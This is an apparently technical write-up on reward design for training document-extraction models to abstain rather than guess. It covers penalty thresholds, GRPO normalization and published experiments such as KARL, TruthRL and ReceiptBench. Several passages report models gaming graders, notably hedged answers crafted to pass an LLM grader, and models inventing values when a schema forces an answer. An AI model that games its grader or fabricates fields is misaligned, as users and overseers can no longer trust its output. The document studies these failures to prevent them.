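Exams have long used such penalties. Frary, in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes formula scoring, which subtracts a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. With k options per question, the usual penalty is 1 / (k − 1), so a wrong answer to a five-option question loses a quarter of a point. The threshold is then 1 / k, and a random guess earns nothing on average. Students who can rule out even one option should guess, and Frary explains that students are told to omit a question only if they would be guessing among all the options.

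The exam penalty is too small for a field with a strong default. It is based on a blind guess being right 1/k of the time, which gives a penalty of 1 for a yes/no field such as tax-exempt. But that field is "false" on 95% of invoices. If a default's base rate is b, guessing it earns nothing on average when the penalty is b / (1 − b). This penalty is 19 for the tax-exempt field, and it equals the exam penalty when b = 1/k.

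Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, rejected the idea that students either know an answer or guess at random, calling it "usually totally implausible". Extraction models also often have partial information, for example when half of a smudged number is legible or a document shows a dollar sign but doesn't identify the country. A penalty has to work for these cases as well as for blind guesses.

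#### Scoring without credit for abstention

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response when a correct answer earns 1 and everything else, including an abstention, earns 0. This holds whatever the model believes about the question, because at least one answer has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper used this kind of scoring. Plain field-average credit scores each field the same way, so training on it never rewards a model for reporting that it can't read a value.

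A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

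Both versions propose telling the model the scoring rule along with the question. To set a threshold t, the penalty should be t / (1 − t). (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the later version.)

### Choosing the size of the penalty

For each invoice field, the formula b / (1 − b) gives the penalty at which always answering with the default earns no more than always abstaining:

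| Field | How often the default is correct | Penalty that makes it worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | 85% | 5.7 |
| Document type | 90% | 9 |
| Tax-exempt | 95% | 19 |
| Purchase-order number | 60% | 1.5 |
| Total amount | close to 0% | close to 0 |

These penalties can leave a lot of fields unanswered. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 invoices into three groups by how well it can make out the currency. It is right 99% of the time on 600 invoices that print a currency code, 80% of the time on 300 that offer only indirect clues, and 60% of the time on 100 that show nothing useful. The best policy at each penalty gives these results:

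| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 894 | 106 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 894 | 106 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 834 | 66 | 100 |
| 5.7 | 85% | 594 | 6 | 400 |

Raising the penalty from 3 to 5.7 removes 60 wrong currencies and 240 right ones. Someone then has to fill in the currency by hand on 400 invoices, although the model would have been right on 300 of them.

In this example, a penalty of 5.7 is also much larger than necessary. It is based on the default's accuracy across the whole collection, but the model has to guess only on the 100 invoices that don't show a value, where the default is right 60% of the time. Any penalty above 1.5 would stop the model from guessing on those invoices.

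If 85% of the unreadable invoices were also in dollars, the penalty would have to be above 5.7 to stop the model from guessing dollars, and the model would then leave blank every reading it was less than 85% sure of. A penalty can't discourage a blind guess without discouraging an uncertain reading that is equally likely to be right.

#### What a moderate penalty can recover

A penalty well below the break-even value can still be useful. In the earlier example, a stamp appears on 87 of 1,000 invoices, and 30 of those 87 are tax-exempt. A model that has to answer outputs "false" for all 87, so its output gives no sign that a stamped invoice might be exempt.

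With a penalty of 2 and a score of 0 for abstaining, the threshold for answering is 67%. "False" is right on 57 of the 87 stamped invoices, or 66%, so abstaining is slightly better. On the 913 invoices without a stamp, "false" is right 98% of the time and is still the best answer. The model therefore leaves the 87 stamped invoices for a person to check, including 30 of the 50 exempt ones. In the earlier example, the model trained on balanced data found the same 30 but also marked 57 taxable invoices as exempt.

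The best policy is the same for any penalty from about 1.9 to 45, so a penalty of 19, the break-even value for the tax-exempt default, would have no advantage over a penalty of 2 here. Above 45, the model should leave the field blank on every invoice.

#### Setting the penalty from costs

It usually makes more sense to base the penalty on what errors cost than on the base rate. Suppose a clerk needs 2 minutes to fill in a blank and a wrong value takes 12 minutes to find and correct. A right value saves 2 minutes compared with a blank, and a wrong one wastes 10. Dividing by 2 gives scores of 1 and −5, so the penalty is 5 and the threshold is 83%. In general:

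λ = (cost of a wrong value − cost of a blank) / cost of a blank

Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm from an error depends on the application and the user. A developer tuning a model for one accounts department has only one application to consider, and can measure how long corrections take. If guessing the default still raises the expected score under the penalty the formula gives, the default is accurate enough to be worth having, at least on average. The developer may still want to mark such values as unverified, but a larger penalty would make the output less useful.

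### Fitting the penalty into a 0-to-1 grader

For a service that accepts only rewards between 0 and 1, the developer can add λ to each score and divide by 1 + λ:

| Output | Original score | Converted score | With λ = 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention | 0 | λ / (1 + λ) | 0.85 |
| Wrong value | −λ | 0 | 0 |

The converted score for an abstention equals the answer threshold. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their 2026 experiments because it is easier to explain.

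*Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items* notes that risk-averse students can behave differently under statistically equivalent exam rules. The training update is unaffected by the choice between the two scales because they produce identical advantages. The choice could matter if the prompt describes the scoring to the model, although Kalai and colleagues found similar results with both descriptions in a small test.

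On the converted scale with λ = 5.7, a record with an abstention in every field earns 0.85, so a reward of 0.86 is only slightly better than abstaining everywhere. The guessing floor has to include this all-abstention record.

Lenient matching can undo the penalty. The near miss on an invoice total that earned 0.9 in the earlier example would score higher than the 0.85 for abstaining. The model then scores best by answering whenever its expected similarity is above the threshold, even when its answer is almost certainly not the exact amount. A penalized field therefore needs exact matching or a narrow tolerance.

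If the fields have different penalties, converting each field separately also changes their weights. On the original scale, the gap between a right and a wrong value is 20 for a tax-exempt field with a penalty of 19, and 2.5 for a purchase-order number with a penalty of 1.5. The tax-exempt field therefore has eight times as much influence. After conversion, both gaps are 1. This is usually an improvement, because the developer can set each field's threshold without changing its importance.

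#### How normalization can reset the threshold

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the size of the penalty, just as it can cancel weights on rare values. For example, a task might have currency as its only field and include 100 invoices that don't show it, 85 in dollars and 15 in euros. The penalty is 9, so the threshold for answering is 90% and abstaining is the better policy. For each invoice, two of the four samples answer USD and two abstain.

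| Invoice | Rewards | Advantage for USD | Advantage for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars (85 invoices) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Euros (15 invoices) | −9, −9, 0, 0 | −1 | +1 |

The advantages would be the same with a penalty of 1 or 100. Dollar invoices outnumber euro invoices, so training favors guessing USD, even though that guess earns −0.5 on average and abstaining earns 0. When the model repeats a guess across samples, the threshold for guessing is effectively 50% at any penalty above zero.

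Without the division, the advantage for USD would be +0.5 on each dollar invoice and −4.5 on each euro invoice. The totals would be +42.5 and −67.5, so training would correctly favor abstaining.

The problem is smaller for records with several fields, because differences in the other fields also contribute to the standard deviation. In a large group where half the samples abstain on the currency and each of the other four fields is right in half the samples, the effective threshold is about 89%, close to the intended 90%. It falls toward 50% as the samples increasingly agree on the other fields. A penalty that works early in training may therefore become too weak later, when the remaining errors are mostly guesses.

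The remedies for rare-value weights also apply here. A developer can divide by one number for the whole batch, or omit the division and watch for instability. On a hosted service that doesn't publish its formula, a developer can train two small models, one with a penalty of 1 and the other with a penalty of 9, and compare how often they abstain.

### Experiments with different penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, provide the most direct evidence on how the penalty's size affects a model. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained a separate model for each penalty using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

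For one experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
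| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the smallest penalty. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and right answers by only 0.9 points, while raising it from 5 to 10 cut wrong answers by 2.5 points and right answers by 19 points. When both were graded with a penalty of 2, the model trained with a penalty of 1 scored slightly better than the one trained with 2. The best training penalty may therefore differ from the one that reflects how harmful wrong answers are, so it is worth trying nearby values on a validation set.

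The models tended to abstain on harder problems. On the problems where the model trained with a penalty of 1 usually abstained, the unpenalized model got only 34% right, compared with 88.5% overall. On those where the model trained with a penalty of 10 usually abstained, it got 75% right. Abstaining on these was still correct under that model's reward, which favors answering only when the chance of being right is above 91%. But a user who considers errors less harmful would have lost many correct answers.

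#### When the penalty is too high

If a model can't reach the threshold on any recognizable group of questions, the best policy is never to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the multiple-choice medical questions in MedMCQA. Without a penalty, the model answered nearly everything and was right half the time. With a penalty of 2, it answered 21% of the questions and got 75.5% of those right. With a penalty of 5, it answered 7% and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6% of the questions.

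The same could happen to a single extraction field. If a model is never more than 85% sure of the document type, a penalty of 9 trains it to leave that field blank on every invoice. The model then leaves the field blank without reading the document, just as it used to answer "invoice" without reading. Before training, it is worth checking whether the starting model's most reliable readings of each field are accurate enough to meet the threshold.

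Abstention can also rise temporarily. In a third experiment, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on only about 10% by step 300. It kept abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything and did not start answering again. A developer who sees a sudden rise in blanks should let the run continue for a while before lowering the penalty.

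Every question in these tasks had a correct answer, so the model never had to choose between "I don't know" and "not stated", as it does in extraction. Each response also received a single score, whereas an extraction model must decide separately for each field whether to answer. The results on math and logic may be the better guide, because a model can often check a value against the page, much as it can check a calculation.

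#### Describing the penalty in the prompt

Telling a model about the penalty is much less effective than training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, and their error rates barely changed. Some models did respond to the penalty on harder questions. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a stated penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100 points.

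Kalai and colleagues got somewhat better results on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. Models released since then may follow a stated threshold more closely.

Training one model to handle a range of penalties also had a limited effect. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training on MATH and stated it in the prompt, the abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. Customers may need separate models if errors harm them to very different degrees. A model may learn different penalties for different fields more easily, because each field's penalty can stay the same throughout training.

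Another option is to train one model to state its confidence, then withhold answers whose confidence is below the threshold. In the MATH experiment, this worked about as well as training separate models when the penalty was low. At a penalty of 10, the single model answered 42.7% of problems correctly and 2.6% incorrectly, while the model trained with that penalty answered 62.9% correctly and 2.8% incorrectly. Many of the single model's correct answers had a stated confidence below the 91% threshold.

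### ReceiptBench: a penalty for invented values

*From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan et al., 2026) uses a penalty in a real extraction grader. Its benchmark, ReceiptBench, has 10,656 images of receipts, tickets and hotel bills, with 19 fields to extract from each. Many fields are legitimately empty, such as the departure city on a restaurant receipt. The model returns an empty string for a missing field and has no separate output for uncertainty.

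They first trained the models on labeled examples and then with GRPO. The reward for each field depends on whether the reference has a value and whether the model gives one:

| | Model gives a value | Model leaves the field blank |
|---|---|---|
| Reference has a value | Similarity score from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Reference is empty | −0.5 | +0.3 |

The record's reward is the average over the 19 fields.

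#### The answering rule

Let q be the probability that the field is present, and s the expected similarity of the model's value if it is. Giving a value earns qs − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and a blank earns 0.3(1 − q). Giving a value is therefore better when:

q > 0.8 / (0.8 + s)

A model that can read the value perfectly should answer when the probability that the field is present is above 44%. This threshold rises to 62% if the model's expected similarity is only 0.5, and to 80% if it is 0.2.

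Wang and colleagues kept the reward for a correct blank at 0.3 so that the model wouldn't learn to output only empty strings. Under GRPO, however, only the 0.8 gap between the scores for a correct blank and an invented value matters. All samples for a receipt share the same reference, so adding 0.5 to both scores for an empty field raises every reward in the group equally. As long as every sample parses, scores of 0.8 for a correct blank and 0 for an invented value would produce the same advantages, and they would fit a 0-to-1 grader.

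Plain field-average credit gives 1 for a correct blank and 0 for an invented value, a larger gap than in the ReceiptBench reward. Its threshold for a perfect reader is 50%, so it discourages invented values slightly more, even though it never gives a negative score. The ReceiptBench reward is stricter only than graders with a smaller gap, such as one that gives no credit for correct blanks.

Setting the credit for a correctly blank field at 0.3 does make the average reward easier to interpret. If 40% of a receipt's fields are empty, an all-blank record earns 0.12 and a perfect one earns 0.72, so the all-blank record gets 17% of the maximum. Under plain field-average credit, it would get 40%.

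#### Wrong values in fields that exist

The reward doesn't penalize a wrong value if the document has a value for that field. A completely wrong currency scores 0, the same as a blank. Once the model is sure that a field is present, any guess that might partly match the correct value has a higher expected score than a blank. The −0.5 penalty therefore doesn't discourage the default guesses that matter most, such as answering USD when a receipt shows only "$". Wang and colleagues note that models often default to USD without using the seller's address to identify Canadian or Australian dollars.

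Subtracting 0.5 for these wrong values too would help. A model that is certain the field exists should then give a value only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Below that, it would score better by leaving the field blank, but in this format a blank means the document has no such value, which would be false.

#### Results

The table gives scores before and after GRPO on 2,000 held-out receipts. Line items are the benchmark's only test of nested structure.

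| Model | Overall F1 | Overall precision | Line-item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.7723 → 0.7788 | 0.8134 → 0.8693 | 0.6478 → 0.6215 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.7736 → 0.7950 | 0.8319 → 0.8794 | 0.6462 → 0.6373 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.6496 → 0.4466 | not reported | 0.4509 → 0.2995 |

The two Qwen models improved mainly in precision. Judging by the published F1 and precision scores, overall recall stayed at about 0.72 to 0.73 for the 8-billion-parameter model and fell from about 0.74 to 0.71 for the smaller one. On line items, both models listed fewer wrong items but missed more real ones, with recall falling from 0.62 to 0.53 for the smaller model and from 0.58 to 0.55 for the larger one.

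False positives fell considerably in the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Field | False positives before GRPO | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice date | 410 | 128 | −69% |
| Invoice number | 398 | 142 | −64% |
| Arrival city | 53 | 27 | −49% |
| Currency | 68 | 38 | −44% |
| Seller's city | 147 | 116 | −21% |
| Line items | 2,079 | 1,664 | −20% |

Wang and colleagues attribute these reductions to the penalty, but it can't easily explain all of them, because the −0.5 applies only when the whole field should be empty. An extra line item on a receipt that has other line items can only lower the similarity score. Nearly every receipt probably shows some evidence of its currency, so many of the 68 currency errors may have been misreadings, which score no lower than a blank. The published counts don't separate invented values from misread ones.

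The InternVL3 model failed in a different way. Its reward rose at first, then dropped sharply around steps 220 to 230 as the model moved rapidly away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues suggest that a 2-billion-parameter model may be too small for this kind of training. Since the reward fell, the model had not found a way to raise it by guessing or leaving fields blank. One failed run on a different model family can't establish a minimum size, and using an earlier checkpoint might have avoided most of the drop.

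No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the penalty. The main ablation compares the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without tuning, with supervised training only, with GRPO only, and with both. The appendices compare false positives before and after GRPO and vary the weights in the similarity measure used for evaluation. But the rewards for blanks and invented values don't change between GRPO runs, so the gains in precision could come from the similarity scores or from GRPO training in general.

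Two more runs from the same supervised model would help to settle whether the penalty is responsible for the gains. The first would score an invented value as 0 instead of −0.5, which lowers the threshold for a perfect reader from 44% to 23%. The second would use plain field-average credit, which has a threshold of 50%. If the penalty is responsible, the model should invent more values in the first run than it did with the −0.5 penalty, and slightly fewer in the second.

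## Letting the model leave a field blank

A wrong-value penalty reduces guessing only if the model leaves some fields blank during training. Whether it does depends on the output format and on how the model behaved beforehand. Once blanks score higher than wrong values, the model can start leaving fields blank by default.

### Two kinds of blank

Many schemas use one empty value, usually null, for two different situations. An invoice may have no purchase-order number, or it may have one that the model can't read. The accounts department can process the invoice as it is in the first case, but someone needs to look at the page in the second. If both come out as null, the department can't tell which invoices need checking.

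A shared null also raises the score a model can get by guessing. If the penalty for a wrong value is 3 and scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an abstention scores 0.75. When null also has to serve as the abstention, it scores 0.75 on invoices that have a purchase-order number and 1 on the 60% that don't. A model that outputs null for every invoice then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90 on this field. With separate outputs, always answering "not stated" averages 0.60 and always abstaining averages 0.75.

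*BatteryLake* (2026), a project that extracts metadata about battery-aging datasets, uses the same label whether the source doesn't state a value or the extractor can't determine it. For each field, the extractor returns a value, a supporting quotation, the source and a confidence score. It can abstain, but the record then reads "source page not stated", which counts as correct only when no source states the field. An extractor that abstains because a table is hard to read therefore wrongly reports that the source doesn't state the field.

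With separate outputs and the same penalty of 3, the scores for a field look like this:

| Output | Document contains the field | Document doesn't contain the field |
|---|---|---|
| Right value | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong value | 0 | 0 |
| "Not stated" | 0 | 1 |
| Abstention | 0.75 | 0.75 |

"Not stated" is a possible answer, and the 75% answer threshold applies to it too. If the model is 95% sure that a smudged box contains a number but only 40% sure of its best reading, it should abstain. If it is 97% sure that there is no number anywhere, it should answer "not stated".

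An abstention has to earn the same reward whether or not the document contains the value. Otherwise, abstaining becomes a claim about the document. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) gives abstaining a reward of 1 if the problem lacks necessary information and −1 if it doesn't, while a wrong answer earns 0 either way. A model that is sure the problem is solvable, but can't solve it, therefore scores better with any wrong answer than by abstaining. That suits a project about detecting missing information, but it would teach an extraction model to guess when a number is present but smudged.

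In a closed list such as the currencies, the two blanks, "not stated" and "unsure", can be two more options. A total defined as a number has no room for them, so it needs a separate status field with the options "stated", "not stated" and "unsure". The grader should ignore the value unless the status is "stated". Otherwise the model could attach a guess to an "unsure" and perhaps get credit for it. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of hedging in *KARL*, a method for training models to abstain, when a language model did all the grading. The model learned to write ambiguous answers, which the grader could accept as correct if they contained the right answer and treat as uncertain if they didn't. The researchers now detect abstentions by matching fixed phrases first, and send only the remaining answers to the grader.

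Leaving a field out of the output is a poor way to signal doubt, because a key can also be missing when the output was cut off. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* distinguishes a missing key from an explicit null, but that doesn't show why the key is missing.

### Required fields and closed lists

A schema with a required currency field and the options USD, CAD and EUR has no valid output for an invoice that doesn't show its currency. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how models behave in this situation. The test used 40 social-media posts that came with counts of likes and replies but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted, in one of three formats:

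- a few sentences of prose
- JSON in which every field allowed an escape, either the value "insufficient_evidence" or null
- JSON with required fields, including a closed list of sentiments, and no escape

The table shows how often each model invented a reaction. None of the models had any special tuning for the task.

| Model | Prose | JSON with an escape | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
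| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 always invented a reaction when the format didn't allow it to decline, but almost never when it could. Haiku's rate was 0% because it refused to produce the JSON at all, as Opus also did in 39 of 53 trials. An extraction pipeline would record those refusals as errors.

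The escape made little difference to most of the open-weight models, the kind developers usually tune. Usman also ran five of them with constrained decoding, which limits outputs to what the schema allows. In about 200 trials with the escape available, they never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. They were able to produce it, since they used it 12 times for the level of controversy, the least important field.

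Closed lists led to more invented values than free text. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form for each of 20 untranscribed support calls. It invented the customer's sentiment, a required choice from a list, all 20 times, but never invented a customer quote, because it could write in the text field that none was available. Usman recommends adding an escape value to every required list. Instructions are a weaker remedy, since telling the model not to infer sentiment when fields were required had no effect on four of the six models tested, though each model had only ten trials.

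These inputs clearly lacked the information, so the right output was "not stated". The results are weaker evidence about smudged or ambiguous values, where the model should abstain. Usman's "insufficient_evidence" could mean either "not stated" or an abstention.

### Options the model never samples

The open-weight results matter because training can't reinforce an abstention that no sample contains, as with the missing purchase-order number earlier. If a model abstains on 1% of the fields it can't read, a group of eight samples will contain an abstention for a given unreadable field only about 8% of the time.

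Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* with Granite, a 2-billion-parameter IBM model. They offered it "I don't know" as an answer to competition math problems, and it used that answer 0.03% of the time, so only about one in 400 groups of eight answers contains an abstention. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model didn't abstain at all.

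They then tried supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. One version replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". The other replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong.

| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 66% |
| Random examples first | 35.0% | 39.0% | 26.0% | 57% |
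| Examples from the model's errors first | 21.3% | 44.4% | 33.7% | 39% |

Supervised fine-tuning got the model to abstain, but its accuracy on the questions it answered also fell, so it abstained on the wrong questions or became worse at math. Jha and colleagues suspect that the supervised data contained too many abstentions, and suggest 10–20% for random examples and 20–30% for examples based on errors. The comparison is rough because the runs with supervised fine-tuning used a lower abstention reward of −0.5, and the test sets had only around 100 questions.

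For extraction, the examples only have to introduce the option of leaving a field blank, because the reward can adjust how often the model uses it. A developer could sample the starting model several times on each training document and replace a field's value with "unsure" where few of the samples are right. Most of the examples should mix values and abstentions in the same record, so that the model doesn't learn to leave whole records blank.

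The order of training also matters. Gao and colleagues found that a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else quickly drove abstention to zero. When they switched to a reward that favored abstaining on hard questions, the model still never abstained, because none of its sampled answers were abstentions. The same could happen to an extraction model already trained for a long time on plain field-average credit. Adding an "unsure" option and a penalty in a second run may have no effect without new supervised examples.

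The training set also needs enough documents the model can't read. When Gao and colleagues trained on questions that the starting model answered correctly about 90% of the time, the tuned model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

### When abstaining becomes the default

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 and an answer threshold of 50%. The paper compares this with a binary reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the binary reward gives both −1, while the three-level reward reinforces the abstention.

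Their most relevant test for extraction used Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than half, and the model still gave more right answers than before training. Without the retrieved documents, right answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%. Invoices usually contain the answer too, which is a reason to expect that an extraction model can learn to abstain without losing many right values.

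Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a right answer to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores slightly higher than the one trained with 0 (51.6 against 49.2).

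#### How abstention takes over

The same three-level reward worked less well for Gao and colleagues, who used it on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. They gave Llama 3.1 8B no documents, so it had to answer from memory. In some runs the model stopped answering altogether.

Their explanation is that early in training, most of the groups that affect how often the model abstains contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If three of four samples are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. These figures are the same for any abstention reward above the reward for a wrong answer. Such groups push the model toward abstaining, even on questions it could have learned to answer. Once every sample abstains, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question.

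When the model gets a question right 20% of the time, abstaining is the best choice under this reward, so the update is correct at that point. But the model then stops answering questions on which more practice would have raised its accuracy. The binary reward raised the share of right answers from 38.7% to 56.3%, which shows how much room there was for improvement.

#### KARL's two stages

Gao and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on the other samples in the group of eight. Right answers always get +1 and wrong answers always get −1. Abstentions get +1 if none of the eight samples is right, and −1 otherwise.

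In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use this reward, and the other half use a binary reward that gives 0 to both wrong answers and abstentions. Under the binary reward, a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect, so the model can improve its answers without being pushed to abstain. The questions that use this reward keep some abstentions in the samples. In the second stage, all the questions use this reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

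| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| KARL, binary reward for the whole first stage | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

The best of the three main methods depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, the binary reward gives the best result when λ is below 0.5, KARL when it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the three-level reward when it is higher. The clerk in the earlier example, for whom λ was 5, would therefore be better off with the model trained on the three-level reward, even though KARL is meant to improve on it.

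KARL's reward has no setting for how harmful a wrong answer is. In a group of eight samples where the other seven all give an answer, abstaining earns more reward on average only if the chance of being right is below about 20%. With groups of four, that threshold rises to about a third, because a small group is more likely to contain no right answer. In line with this, the model abstained on 56.8% of questions when Gao and colleagues reduced the group size to four. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is very likely to be right would have to add a penalty for wrong answers or use KARL only early in training.

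#### Small changes in the reward

Jha and colleagues found that a small change in the abstention reward can have a very large effect. They trained Granite and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four-option medical exam questions, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each cell shows the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
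|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

The answer threshold explains much of this. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a threshold of 25% the model has no reason to abstain. Granite initially got about 47% of its answers right, and its abstentions jumped when the threshold passed that figure. Qwen started out more accurate and changed more gradually.

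The threshold doesn't fully explain why Granite abstained on 100% of the questions. When abstaining earned 0, the model still answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right. Even with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, answering those questions would have earned more (0.43 on average). The model therefore seems to have stopped giving answers that were worth giving, as in the collapse that Gao and colleagues describe, though 21% of such a small test set is only about 20 answers.

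#### When several fields share one reward

In all these experiments, each output was a single answer with its own reward. In extraction, the reward covers a whole record, which makes a collapse less likely for any one field but creates a new risk for complete records.

The pressure on one field is weaker when the record has other fields, because they add variation to the reward. Suppose a quarter of a large group of samples abstain on the purchase-order number and the rest misread it. With the three-level reward and no other fields, abstaining raises a sample's advantage by 2.3. With four other fields of equal weight, each right in half the samples, it raises the advantage by only about 0.5.

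The new risk is that the model leaves every field blank. For example, the model might be able to read only the currency and the document type on a bad scan. Suppose three samples fill in all five fields and get two right and three wrong, so each earns a reward of (2 − 3) / 5 = −0.2. A fourth sample abstains on every field and earns 0. Its advantage is +1.73, so the update makes abstaining more likely even on the two legible fields. The best record would give those two values and abstain on the rest, for a reward of 0.4, but training can't reinforce it unless it appears in the samples.

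Higher penalties make this problem worse. With a penalty of 5, a record with four right values and one wrong one scores (4 − 5) / 5 = −0.2, which is also less than a blank record scores. Starting with a low penalty would help. Computing a separate advantage for each field would also help, because the right values on the bad scan would keep their credit.

KARL's rule also has to be applied to each field separately. If it were applied to whole records, it would reward abstaining on about half of the documents, because the earlier model that gets each of five fields right 60% of the time would produce no perfect record in 52% of groups of eight. The rule also needs a grader with access to all the samples in a group, so it won't work on a service that grades outputs one at a time. Estimating beforehand which questions are too hard is possible on any service, but it didn't help Wei and colleagues,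 who sampled the starting model 256 times per question and rewarded abstention where no sample was right. With the three-level reward, this left the average rate of wrong answers almost unchanged (18.9% against 18.8%) and slightly reduced the rate of right ones. They suggest that the estimates went out of date as the model improved.

### Stating a confidence for each field

A developer can ask the model for a value and a confidence for every field instead of choosing an answer threshold before training. The user then decides which values to accept. "Not stated" can have a confidence like any other answer.

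Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR. Its reward combines correctness with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. With c for the confidence:

reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − c)²

reward for a wrong answer = −c²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the model scores best on average when it reports its true probability of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward also favors the most probable answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p². For an ambiguous "$" that has an 80% chance of meaning US dollars and a 20% chance of meaning Canadian dollars, the expected reward is 0.64 for USD and 0.04 for CAD.

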